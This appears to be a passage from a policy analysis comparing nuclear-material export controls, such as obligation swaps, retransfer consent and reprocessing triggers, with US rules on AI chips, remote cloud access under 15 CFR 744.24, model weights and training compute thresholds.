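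Because a label applies to a quantity of uranium rather than to particular atoms, operators can transfer labels without moving the uranium. In a training example from the US Department of Energy, one facility gives up Australian obligations on 500 kilograms of uranium, including 20 kilograms of uranium-235, and another accepts them. The two quantities must match in amount, isotopic composition and chemical form. Such exchanges avoid a shipment or simplify accounting.

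In 1988 the German magazine Der Spiegel alleged that Euratom and the German firm Nukem had used obligation swaps to get around Australia's veto on enrichment above 20 percent. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*, the responsible minister replied that the highly enriched uranium by then carried an American obligation, and that an equivalent amount of material elsewhere still carried the Australian one. Friends of the Earth argued that actual Australian atoms could and did end up in French and British weapons programs. The parliamentary committee wanted much more evidence before it would call equivalence a loophole.

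The critics are right that nobody can trace the atoms. Equivalence protects the total instead, because a country can't put more material to a forbidden use than it holds free of the restriction. This limit is weak in a country with plenty of unrestricted uranium, but full IAEA safeguards make up for that in states without nuclear weapons.

Swaps across borders get closer scrutiny. In 1986, Euratom proposed one involving Canadian and American material. Peterson, an assistant director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had no objection, but he told the Energy Department that the swap was functionally a retransfer from Euratom to Canada and should go through the Section 131 procedure.

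One batch can carry obligations to several countries. Britain has one accounting code for material under its American agreement, another for material under its Australian agreement, and a third, T, for Australian uranium enriched in the United States, which falls under both. If an American plant had enriched the Australian uranium in the blend above, the utility would need consent from both countries to reprocess those 114 kilograms of plutonium. The World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Fuel Market* explains that companies swap material partly to avoid such overlapping obligations. Some suppliers attach no obligation to certain exports because they consider IAEA safeguards sufficient.

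### How well the United States tracks its own material

The United States has kept much thinner records than Australia. For *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a current inventory of American nuclear material abroad, by country, site and quantity, but neither agency produced one. GAO also read all 27 agreements in force, examined the database that records American nuclear exports since 1950, interviewed American, foreign and IAEA officials, and visited sites in four countries.

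The database recorded exports from the United States and some later retransfers, but not what foreign reactors had since burned or produced. Its managers told the auditors not to use it to estimate current inventories. Most agreements let the United States ask a partner for inventory figures, but American officials asked only five partners for them every year. The report for Japan ran to 69 pages, and the one for all of Euratom, then 27 countries, was a single page.

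In 1992 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 90 days to find out what had become of past exports of highly enriched uranium. According to the audit, the agencies verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still abroad, less than 7 percent. Their estimates matched the partner's in 22 cases and differed in six. In eight more, the partner did not answer in time.

The other 16 tonnes were not necessarily missing. Energy Department officials told GAO they believed more than 10 tonnes were in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan. But the agencies had not finished comparing their records with their partners' and had stopped trying after 1993.

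GAO also found that the agreements gave American officials no right to enter foreign sites to check security. Teams made 55 visits by invitation from 1994 through 2010 and found that the hosts met international guidelines about half the time.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Tracking* reports that the agencies rejected the call for comprehensive tracking as unwarranted and impractical. The Energy Department pointed to IAEA inspections. Those inspections address the worry about diversion, but they don't track origin labels, so they can't show the United States which plutonium it has consent rights over. The department also raised a more practical objection, that if it asked Australia for reports on each facility, it would have to reciprocate with reports on hundreds of American ones.

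Some of this has improved. GAO records that the Energy Department completed an initial inventory of highly enriched uranium abroad in 2013, and that by June 2017 it had begun a plutonium reconciliation it expected to take years. But as of September 2016, no agency had built a central database of material abroad. The State Department never sought access rights, because it didn't think partners would accept them. *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported another GAO finding, that American teams had gone more than 20 years without visiting 11 sites with over 3,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

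American consent rights kept working through all this because host countries do most of the tracking. Japan knows which of its fuel is US-obligated, and it requests consent or relies on its advance consent accordingly. The supplier's own records matter most when a host stays silent, and in those cases the United States would often have had little information.

### Following a chip into a server

Chips are much easier to track than uranium. They have serial numbers and do not blend together, so tracking them requires no principle of equivalence. A data center that bought 10,000 chips should still be able to show the same 10,000, minus failures, three years later.

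But a serial number only helps if someone keeps recording where the chip is. An exporter's sales records have the same weakness as the American nuclear database, since they may show only the first buyer. To do what Australia does, BIS would need annual stock reports from every holder and would have to check them against shipments and resales.

The American export control list already covers computers and assemblies built around AI accelerators, as well as the chips themselves. If a Taiwanese company mounts eight accelerators in a server, the United States therefore keeps the authority it has over them under the foreign direct product rule.

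Foreign manufacturers usually rely on the de minimis exemption to avoid the American rules. It normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. On the 25 percent test alone, a foreign machine worth $1 million with $200,000 of American chips inside would be exempt. BIS has removed this exemption for chips that go to data centers covered by its November 2026 end-use control. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, because the claim on American chips continues after they are built into a foreign product, however small their share of it.

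The see-through rule is stricter than nuclear practice in one way. Nuclear accountants would give a supplier a proportional claim on a mixture, while the rule can hold up a whole server because of the chips inside it. The difference makes some sense, since a server can't be divided for shipment.

Computing power from different countries' chips can blend. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the target of its new rule as "computing power, based on U.S. technology" in foreign data centers. If such a center has both American and Chinese chips, an operator might split one customer's job across them. The operator could still account for each group's share by adding up its capacity in total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's power. Accounting for each group's share of the job's output would be much harder.

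### Are model weights the plutonium?

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. Like plutonium, the weights did not exist when the supplier shipped its goods, and they may be what the supplier worries about most.

BIS briefly wrote this idea into law. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A companion foreign direct product rule extended the claim to weights trained abroad on advanced chips under American authority. A company that trained such a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed an American license to send the weights elsewhere. This closely resembles the rule on plutonium from an American-supplied reactor. But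 BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it deleted the entry in November 2026, so the control was never tested in practice.

The case for treating model weights as a product of the chips starts from the fact that an American claim limited to the chips would not cover them. A tenant could train a model on American hardware in Malaysia, download the weights and run them on Chinese chips at home, and the United States would have no say over the weights. This would be like controlling fuel rods but not the plutonium inside them.

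Nuclear law already lets a supplier state claim material that contains nothing it supplied. When an American reactor makes plutonium from Kazakh uranium, the United States claims the plutonium because its equipment was necessary to produce it. The same reasoning could cover model weights, even though they contain nothing of the chip and owe at least as much to the developer's data and engineers. A chip is more like a reactor than like fuel, since training doesn't use it up. Weights carry no mark of the hardware that trained them, but this matters little because obligated plutonium has no mark either.

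Copying is the more serious problem. Nuclear accounting works because matter is conserved. An inspector takes the opening stock, adds what came in and what the reactor produced, subtracts shipments and losses, and compares the result with what is in the store. A theft of 8 kilograms shows up as a shortfall, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so the same check would find nothing missing. A right to demand the weights back would also be nearly worthless, because the holder could return one copy and keep another.

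Proportionality doesn't work for models either. If a developer does 60 percent of a training run on American chips and the rest on Chinese ones, the American share can be calculated, but there is no way to label 60 percent of the resulting model. The origin state would have to claim the whole model, or claim nothing when its share falls below some threshold. It would also have to decide whether its claim covers derived models. A second developer may train a smaller model on the first one's answers, and a third may merge that model with another. Recycled plutonium also passes its label on to new plutonium, but always as a share of a measured mass.

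A better counterpart to weights in the Atomic Energy Act is sensitive nuclear technology, such as the know-how to build a centrifuge, which can be copied without limit. The Act attaches conditions to the plants and material that a buyer makes with the know-how, without counting copies. BIS seems to have viewed weights similarly, since the E in their classification, 4E091, marks the control list's category for technology.

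A consent right over model weights could cover the first transfer of an unpublished file, and perhaps the data centers that run it. This right would have some value while few people had the file. But it would be a secrecy rule, and no annual accounts would show whether anyone had broken it. It would in practice end once someone leaked or published the weights.

### Whose chip is it?

Australia has a claim on the uranium it mines, the United States gets another if it enriches that uranium, and whoever supplied the reactor may have a third. If the same rules applied to AI chips, four countries could have claims on one accelerator, because an American company designs it, a Taiwanese company makes it on Dutch lithography machines, and the memory beside it may be Korean. A Malaysian company that wanted to sell its servers to a buyer in Thailand would then need consent from all four.

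Only the United States has a worldwide rule that claims control over foreign-made AI chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea license exports from their own territory, and none of them is known to assert a general claover chips made elsewhere. The Dutch could make a strong claim, since every leading-edge chip goes through a Dutch machine. The United States contributes no more to the physical chip than Taiwan does, so it is the origin state mostly because it has claimed that role in law and can punish companies that ignore its rules.

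Overlapping nuclear claims are manageable because the host has accepted each one by signing an agreement with the supplier, and because the suppliers have similar aims. Australia, Canada and the United States may differ over the details of reprocessing, but they would all object to the host using the material to build a bomb.

The foreign direct product rule rests on no such agreement, and other countries can copy it. China's commerce ministry did so on October 9, 2025, in Announcement 61. According to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), this was the first time China had imposed export controls on foreign-made rare-earth items. Rare earths are metals used in products such as magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, and China dominates their processing.

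The announcement covered controlled rare-earth items from China that were already abroad and foreign products made with certain Chinese rare-earth technology. It also covered some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, or $30 of a $30,000 product. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items* compares this threshold to the American de minimis rule. The usual American threshold is 25 percent, though the United States has gone below 0.1 percent for some chips through its see-through provision. China also said it would review applications involving advanced chipmaking case by case.

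The 0.1 percent test was due to start on December 1, 2025, but never did. China and the United States reached a truce after their presidents met in South Korea, and Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) lists Announcement 61 among the measures that China suspended until November 10, 2026. On November 9, China extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). As of early December 2026, the rule is suspended but not repealed, and China could bring it back within weeks.

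If it does, some hardware in third countries could carry both an American and a Chinese claim. A label swap couldn't simplify this, because the two suppliers want opposite things. The United States wants data centers to deny Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. China could make its own consent depend on not serving the American military, or on not turning Chinese customers away. A Malaysian operator under both claims might be unable to choose any set of customers without breaking one country's rules.

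## Whether renting out computing power is a retransfer

A nuclear retransfer is easy to recognize. If a Japanese utility sends American-origin spent fuel to France, a ship carries the fuel there and both countries update their nuclear material accounts. When a Chinese company rents 800 accelerators in a data center outside Tokyo, the chips stay in their racks and the Japanese operator still owns them, but the company can train and run models on them much as it could if they were in Shanghai.

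Like companies that rent out computing power, uranium enrichment companies sell a service and keep their equipment. Supplier states keep control through the customer's uranium, whose obligations still apply after enrichment. Now that BIS has deleted its control on model weights, a data center has no comparable output over which the origin state can claim control.

A reactor's electricity, by contrast, carries no obligations. Krško, an American-built reactor in Slovenia, sends half its power to Croatia, and neither country needs American consent for that. Much of the legal argument about remote access is about whether computing power is like this electricity, which the machine's owner may sell to anyone, or whether taking on a new customer changes what the machine is for. For almost eighteen years, BIS held that computing power was like electricity.

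### Cloud computing before November 2026

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The regulations cover goods, software and technology. A company that lets a foreign customer run calculations on its machines sends the customer none of these, so there is no export to license. BIS similarly reasoned that a foreigner could use a program on an American server without causing an export, as long as the user could not download the program or receive its code.

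The opinion did little harm while Chinese companies could buy the chips. After the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a Chinese company that could not legally import them could still rent them from a foreign data center.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, shows how much it mattered legally whether chips were exported or rented out. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a suspicion that Megaspeed also sold Chinese companies remote access. Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been illegal, but renting them out to Chinese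 companies generally would not have been.

BIS tried to narrow the gap in a few ways. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the output of rented computing power, in the form of model weights. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider could be aiding and abetting a violation if its customer trained a controlled model and exported it without permission. Providers were supposed to ask customers about their plans and apply for a license if one was needed, but BIS never enforced any of these provisions.

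In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a narrower policy statement. A cloud provider might need a license if it knew that its chips would train models for companies from arms-embargoed countries, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement applied even to chips the provider already had, because BIS treated the new use as an in-country transfer. The statement probably constrained very little, since few operators would know that much about a customer's model. But BIS reused the legal idea eighteen months later.

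Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. It would have made remote access a controlled act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so that BIS could require a license for it without having to find a transfer of hardware. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. The Senate did not pass the first, and the second appears to have stalled there. BIS's November 2026 rule relies on the existing controls on exports, reexports and transfers rather than the power the bill would have created.

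### Conditions on the chips sold to China

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China put conditions on remote access, but only for chips sent to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to list the remote users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or who have an ultimate parent company there. The exporter must also state in its application that the buyer's facility will limit cloud services, including training and running models, to keep unauthorized parties out.

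These conditions look a bit like consent rights because they cover what happens after delivery, but BIS weighs the list of users when it decides on the license. After that, the buyer's main duty is to keep unauthorized users off the machines, which is closer to a promise of proper use than to a duty to ask permission first.

The January rule also kept a presumption of denial for anything Chinese companies bought outside China. A Chinese developer could therefore apply for H200s in Shanghai with some hope of success, but would expect a refusal for its own data center in Malaysia. It could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without anyone having to apply for a license.

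By late August the US government was considering limits on this kind of rental, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. Nvidia acted first, telling foreign cloud providers in early November that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A seller can enforce such a condition as long as the buyer wants more chips. But the condition is loose, because a large provider could meet it while renting tens of thousands of accelerators to Chinese tenants.

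### Section 744.24 step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. As an interim final rule, it could take effect before the public commented. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

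The most relevant part is a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. It requires a license from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers built around them, if they know the items are for a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. It applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States.

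The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person ignored known facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a distributor that sells 5,000 accelerators to a new company with one Chinese customer can't protect itself by not asking who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control.

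As with direct sales of chips, a customer is classified by where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not where the user is. The Shanghai office of a German company therefore does not count as Chinese. Indirect supply also counts. If a Japanese operator rents its chips to a broker in Singapore, and the broker sublets them to a Chinese developer, the operator is still supplying the developer.

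A significant amount means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), summed across the chips involved. Data centers count together if they are linked, which Morrison Foerster explains as being networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. If a Chinese tenant rents 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips from an operator in Tokyo and another 400 from the same operator in Osaka, each site is well below the threshold, but the operator is above it if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

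It is less clear whether to count several tenants together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" when it describes the new control and to "companies" when it describes existing data centers. An operator with five unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 200 H100s, is far below the threshold if each tenant is counted separately but above it if all five are counted together, so a cautious operator would add them up.

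The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception makes the rule depend on what the tenant is computing as well as on who the tenant is. That is awkward for the operator, because a tenant can switch the same servers from ranking videos to training a language model, and the contract and invoice may look the same.

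BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. This is milder than the January policy for selling chips to a Chinese company outside China, so renting still has a better chance of approval than buying. But without a presumption, applicants have little idea of what to expect, and the rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is not yet clear how BIS will use its discretion.

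Data centers that were already serving such customers get 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions." That penalty matters mainly to operators that need more chips. An operator that has all the hardware it wants for the next few years, and whose Chinese tenants pay well, has less reason to comply.

### The threshold in chips

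TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result, excluding marketing figures that assume many of the numbers are zero. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold of 12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is 757.96, so a tenant exceeds it with its 758th chip.

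The same calculation with the manufacturers' figures for newer chips gives much smaller numbers.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | about 60,000 | about 200 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | about 140,000 | about 86 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the threshold. Two racks of Rubin chips exceed it, based on Nvidia's figure for training speed. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips at once, and a single row in a modern data center can hold more than the rule allows.

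TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A tenant that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 750 for three years never does, even though it could train a substantial model in a few months. Limits on nuclear material are instead set by quantity, so a country that separates one kilogram a month reaches the IAEA's 8 kilograms in eight months.

A fixed threshold in TPP will also get stricter as chips improve, because fewer chips will be needed to reach it (86 instead of 758 after roughly four years). Whether this is a flaw depends on what BIS wants to limit. If it wants to limit the models a tenant can train, and developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power, even a constant threshold becomes more permissive over time. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how companies must add up their sites as key issues for public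 comments.

### When the use changes after the sale

The clause that most resembles a nuclear consent right covers chips that are already in place. Suppose a Japanese company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 to rent to Japanese universities and manufacturers. The United States didn't require a license for the sale, and the company has never dealt with BIS. In 2027, a Chinese developer offers to rent 800 of the chips. Under § 744.24, the company must get an American license before it accepts, even though it won't be moving or selling the chips.

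The Bureau of Industry and Security says the duty falls on the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer." According to Morrison Foerster, it applies even if the person holding the chips took no part in the original transaction. If the Japanese company had sold its building and everything inside to a Korean investor in 2026, the investor would have to apply, even if the seller never mentioned American export law.

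BIS treats the arrival of a new tenant as a change of end use, and therefore as an in-country transfer, if the tenant's headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the listed places and the amount of computing power is large enough.

The older position still applies to everyone else. Wiley Rein read the rule as materially narrowing the carve-out for cloud services, but not entirely overturning it. A Chinese company that rents 100 H100s in Tokyo is still buying a service, as is an Indian company that rents 10,000. Treating every new customer as a transfer would be drastic. In Malaysia, where any transfer of advanced chips between local companies can now need a license, an operator would have to apply to BIS each time it signed up a customer, wherever that customer was from.

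Relying on transfers also leaves out chips in the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has not been exported, reexported, or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 10,000 accelerators there without triggering § 744.24, though it would need a license to rent them in Tokyo. The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS a better basis for covering both cases because it addressed access rather than hardware.

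Some changes of use happen without the operator doing anything differently. A Chinese company might take over a Singaporean tenant with 1,000 H100s, so that the operator is now supplying a Chinese-owned customer. A Chinese tenant that relied on the exception for recommender systems might start training a general-purpose model instead. In both cases, whether the operator needs a license may depend on when it learns of the change.

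### The clause beside nuclear retransfer consent

The nuclear duty binds the host government. If a Japanese utility sells its reactor to another Japanese company, the new owner doesn't have to sign anything with the United States, because Japan remains bound and applies the conditions through its own law. The chip duty binds whoever has the hardware. This provides much the same continuity without a treaty, but it relies on each new owner learning about an obligation under foreign law that the host government may not accept.

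Ignorance is also less of an excuse under a government's promise than under § 744.24. If American-origin fuel left Japan without American consent, Japan would probably be in breach even if its officials did not know the fuel was gone. A Japanese data center operator that did not know who owned its tenant, and had made reasonable efforts to find out, would not have needed a license under § 744.24.

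The chip rule reaches further inside the host country than nuclear practice does. Section 123 bars transfers to "unauthorized persons" without American consent, but cooperation agreements generally let each government authorize people on its own territory. The United States concentrates on material that is about to leave the country. Japan can let one domestic utility take over another's American fuel without much American involvement. With chips, the United States claims the right to decide who may use a machine in Tokyo, even if the machine never moves.

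The chip rule covers far fewer customers, however. Japan needs consent or advance consent to send American fuel abroad, whether the recipient is in France or Pakistan, and no general allowance lets it send several hundred fuel rods without consent. The chip rule does not apply to most foreign tenants, or to any Chinese tenant below the threshold.

When the United States approves a retransfer of nuclear material, the recipient's government normally takes on the obligations along with the material, as France does for what arrives at La Hague. When an operator rents out computing power, it keeps the chips and still answers to BIS, and the tenant takes on neither the chips nor the obligations. The licensed activity continues for as long as the contract runs, so BIS has to approve an ongoing relationship, which is more like consent to run a reprocessing plant than consent to one shipment. The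 operator can end the relationship within minutes by closing the tenant's account, but the tenant keeps any models it has already downloaded.

A nuclear retransfer requires approval by the Secretary of Energy, the concurrence of the Secretary of State and a published notice. BIS decides on chip licenses through a mostly confidential interagency process in which the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review applications and appeal decisions. Outsiders can read why the Energy Department let 186 fuel assemblies leave Sydney, but they may never learn that BIS allowed a Chinese company to rent 20,000 accelerators in Japan, or on what conditions.

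The nuclear duty lasts as long as the material does, even if the agreement ends. A chip likewise remains under American authority until someone scraps it, usually after five to ten years. The bigger difference is that the chip duty is easier to change. Section 123 is a statute and the agreements bind two governments, so an American official can't quickly rewrite Japan's obligations. BIS introduced § 744.24 in three days without prior comment, and a later administration could drop it as quickly. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it.

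Being able to impose new conditions quickly has some advantages for the origin state. When Congress added conditions to nuclear cooperation in 1978, Japan kept its 1968 agreement until a new one took effect in 1988, while data centers with Chinese tenants were given 90 days.

### Old deployments, hidden owners and split clusters

Supporters of the rule say it closes a loophole. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS filed the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

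Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those arrangements were lawful, the operators have until February to get a license, but if they were already illegal, the government could pursue the operators for conduct they thought BIS had approved in 2009.

BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", under which exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips for a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere. On that view, an exporter who sold chips to a Malaysian operator knowing that one Chinese company would use all of them might have needed a license all along, since the 2009 opinion covered the sale of a service, not of the chips. This argument is serious where someone set up a data center for a single Chinese tenant, but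 much weaker where an operator bought chips for general use and later took on Chinese customers. The word "extension" and the 90-day period also suggest that BIS was adding something new.

Another objection is that officials will find knowledge hard to prove, particularly for the first sale. A server maker that ships to a new data center may not know who the tenants will be, and the data center may not know either. The clause on later changes partly fixes this, because it requires the operator to apply. By the time a Chinese tenant wants several hundred accelerators, the operator has negotiated a contract worth millions of dollars, checked that the tenant can pay and given it accounts, so it is better placed than almost anyone to know who the customer is.

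Operators may still get a false answer. A Chinese company can rent through a firm in Singapore whose registered owner is a friend of the founder, or through several firms that each stay below the threshold. The duty to investigate indirect ownership and control gives BIS grounds to punish an operator who ignored obvious signs, such as a company with no staff that pays in advance to rent 5,000 chips, but it does little to stop customers who hide their ownership carefully. Nuclear suppliers have less of this problem because they deal with governments, and a country can't create another state to receive spent fuel on its behalf.

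A company can also escape the headquarters test by actually moving its headquarters. Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If the whole corporate group moves and its ultimate parent is no longer in China, the rule may not cover it, even if it keeps the same founders and many of the same engineers. BIS could look at who controls the company, but that is harder to establish than where it is headquartered.

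Tenants who don't want to move can split their demand among operators instead. Ten unconnected operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer, giving it 7,000 chips while each operator stayed below the threshold. Training one model across ten sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and if the developer connected the sites closely enough, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centers. Finished models can run without these connections because each site can answer its own users. The developer could serve a very large number of customers from chips in ten countries, and no operator would have to apply for a license.

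## Whether training a model is like reprocessing spent fuel

The American rule on remote access applies regardless of what a tenant does with the chips, with an exception only for recommender systems. An operator in Tokyo needs the same license whether its Chinese tenant runs a customer-service chatbot or trains a new model. Nuclear suppliers can be more selective. A Japanese utility can run its reactor on American fuel without asking for consent, which it needs only for a few acts, most importantly reprocessing. To be equally selective, a chip supplier would have to find an act in a data center that is as distinct from ordinary use as reprocessing is.

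### Why reprocessing works as a trigger

Reprocessing spent fuel requires a purpose-built plant, not just an ordinary power station. Building one takes years, so the supplier usually knows about the plan long before any fuel goes in. The United States could bargain over Tokai in 1977 because Japan had built the plant but not yet started it.

Reprocessing also takes spent fuel, which is too radioactive to approach, and extracts plutonium that people can carry. A country has to reprocess fuel to make a plutonium bomb, but it could make a bomb from enriched uranium instead, so American agreements require consent for both reprocessing and enrichment.

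Separating the plutonium can be quick. At full capacity, the Tokai plant took a day or two to process 0.8 tonnes of spent fuel, which contain 8 kilograms of plutonium. Most of the time goes into building the plant beforehand and turning the plutonium into metal weapon parts afterward.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines two planning figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for production losses. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn a material into finished metal components for a weapon.

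| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Separated plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates assume that the country already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes with dummy parts and has built the rest of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. By these estimates, reprocessing shortens the path to a weapon from months to weeks, which removes most of the time others would have to react.

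The 8-kilogram figure may be too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They suggest that a highly skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium, and that a country with little skill would need only 6 kilograms for 20 kilotons. If the IAEA lowered its figure substantially, it might also have to change its conversion times.

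### Two readings of "timely warning"

For newer reprocessing plants, American law requires officials to give the most weight to whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the diverting country could build a bomb. People have disagreed since at least the 1980s about what this standard requires.

Leonard Weiss, who worked for Senator John Glenn, a main sponsor of the 1978 law, concluded that the standard was essentially technical. In his reading, officials compare how soon the United States would learn of a diversion with how long the diverting country would then need to finish a weapon. The General Accounting Office considered the technical estimate of conversion time crucial, but stopped just short of calling the standard essentially technical.

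The Reagan administration took a broader view of timely warning when it approved Japan's program, counting Japan's scientific and industrial capabilities, its safeguards record, and political and trade indicators. Greenberg calls this "the whole ball of wax" and objects that it makes the standard redundant, because the law already requires officials to weigh the same political considerations when they judge the overall risk of proliferation, with timely warning as the most important factor. The House committee's report on the 1978 bill also warned that a sudden political shock could lead a country with weapons-usable material to build weapons, and trust in the country's present government does not protect against that.

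The technical reading also fits poorly with Congress's statement that it did not intend a permanent ban. Separated plutonium oxide can be made into a weapon in a few weeks, whoever holds it, so hardly any reprocessing in a country without nuclear weapons could pass a test based strictly on time. The most sensible reading is probably that officials must first work out how much time they would have, and may then consider how likely the country is to cheat.

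Greenberg also distinguishes timely warning from the "timely detection" that the IAEA provides, which means detection within the conversion time. Suppose a country diverts plutonium oxide that it could turn into weapon parts in 21 days, and inspectors discover the loss on day 20. The IAEA has met its standard, but the United States has one day to respond. A chip supplier would need the more demanding standard, timely warning, which leaves enough time to stop the act or respond to it.

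### Four candidate acts

The obvious candidate for a counterpart to reprocessing is starting a training run above a compute threshold, which is a set number of total operations used to train a model. Governments already use such thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) lists the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion), and an American executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report runs above 10^26. Neither required anyone to get permission. The AI Diffusion Rule required permission to export a model's weights, but not to train the model.

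Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a true consent right over training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require developers to get its approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

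A compute threshold defines the act clearly on paper, but nothing physical happens when a training run crosses it. A developer could stop just short, save the model and continue next month. The IAEA has a similar problem with what it calls protracted diversion, in which a country takes small amounts of material that eventually add up to a significant quantity. The answer in both cases is to keep a running total, which for AI means counting all the operations that have gone into a model. The data center's operator can at least see that one customer has kept thousands of chips busy for weeks, and so far nobody has found a way to create a leading model without a large run.

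The threshold for training is far less certain than the one for plutonium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a limit above which training would be prohibited, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Those limits differ by a factor of 1,000, while estimates of the plutonium in a bomb differ by a factor of about eight.

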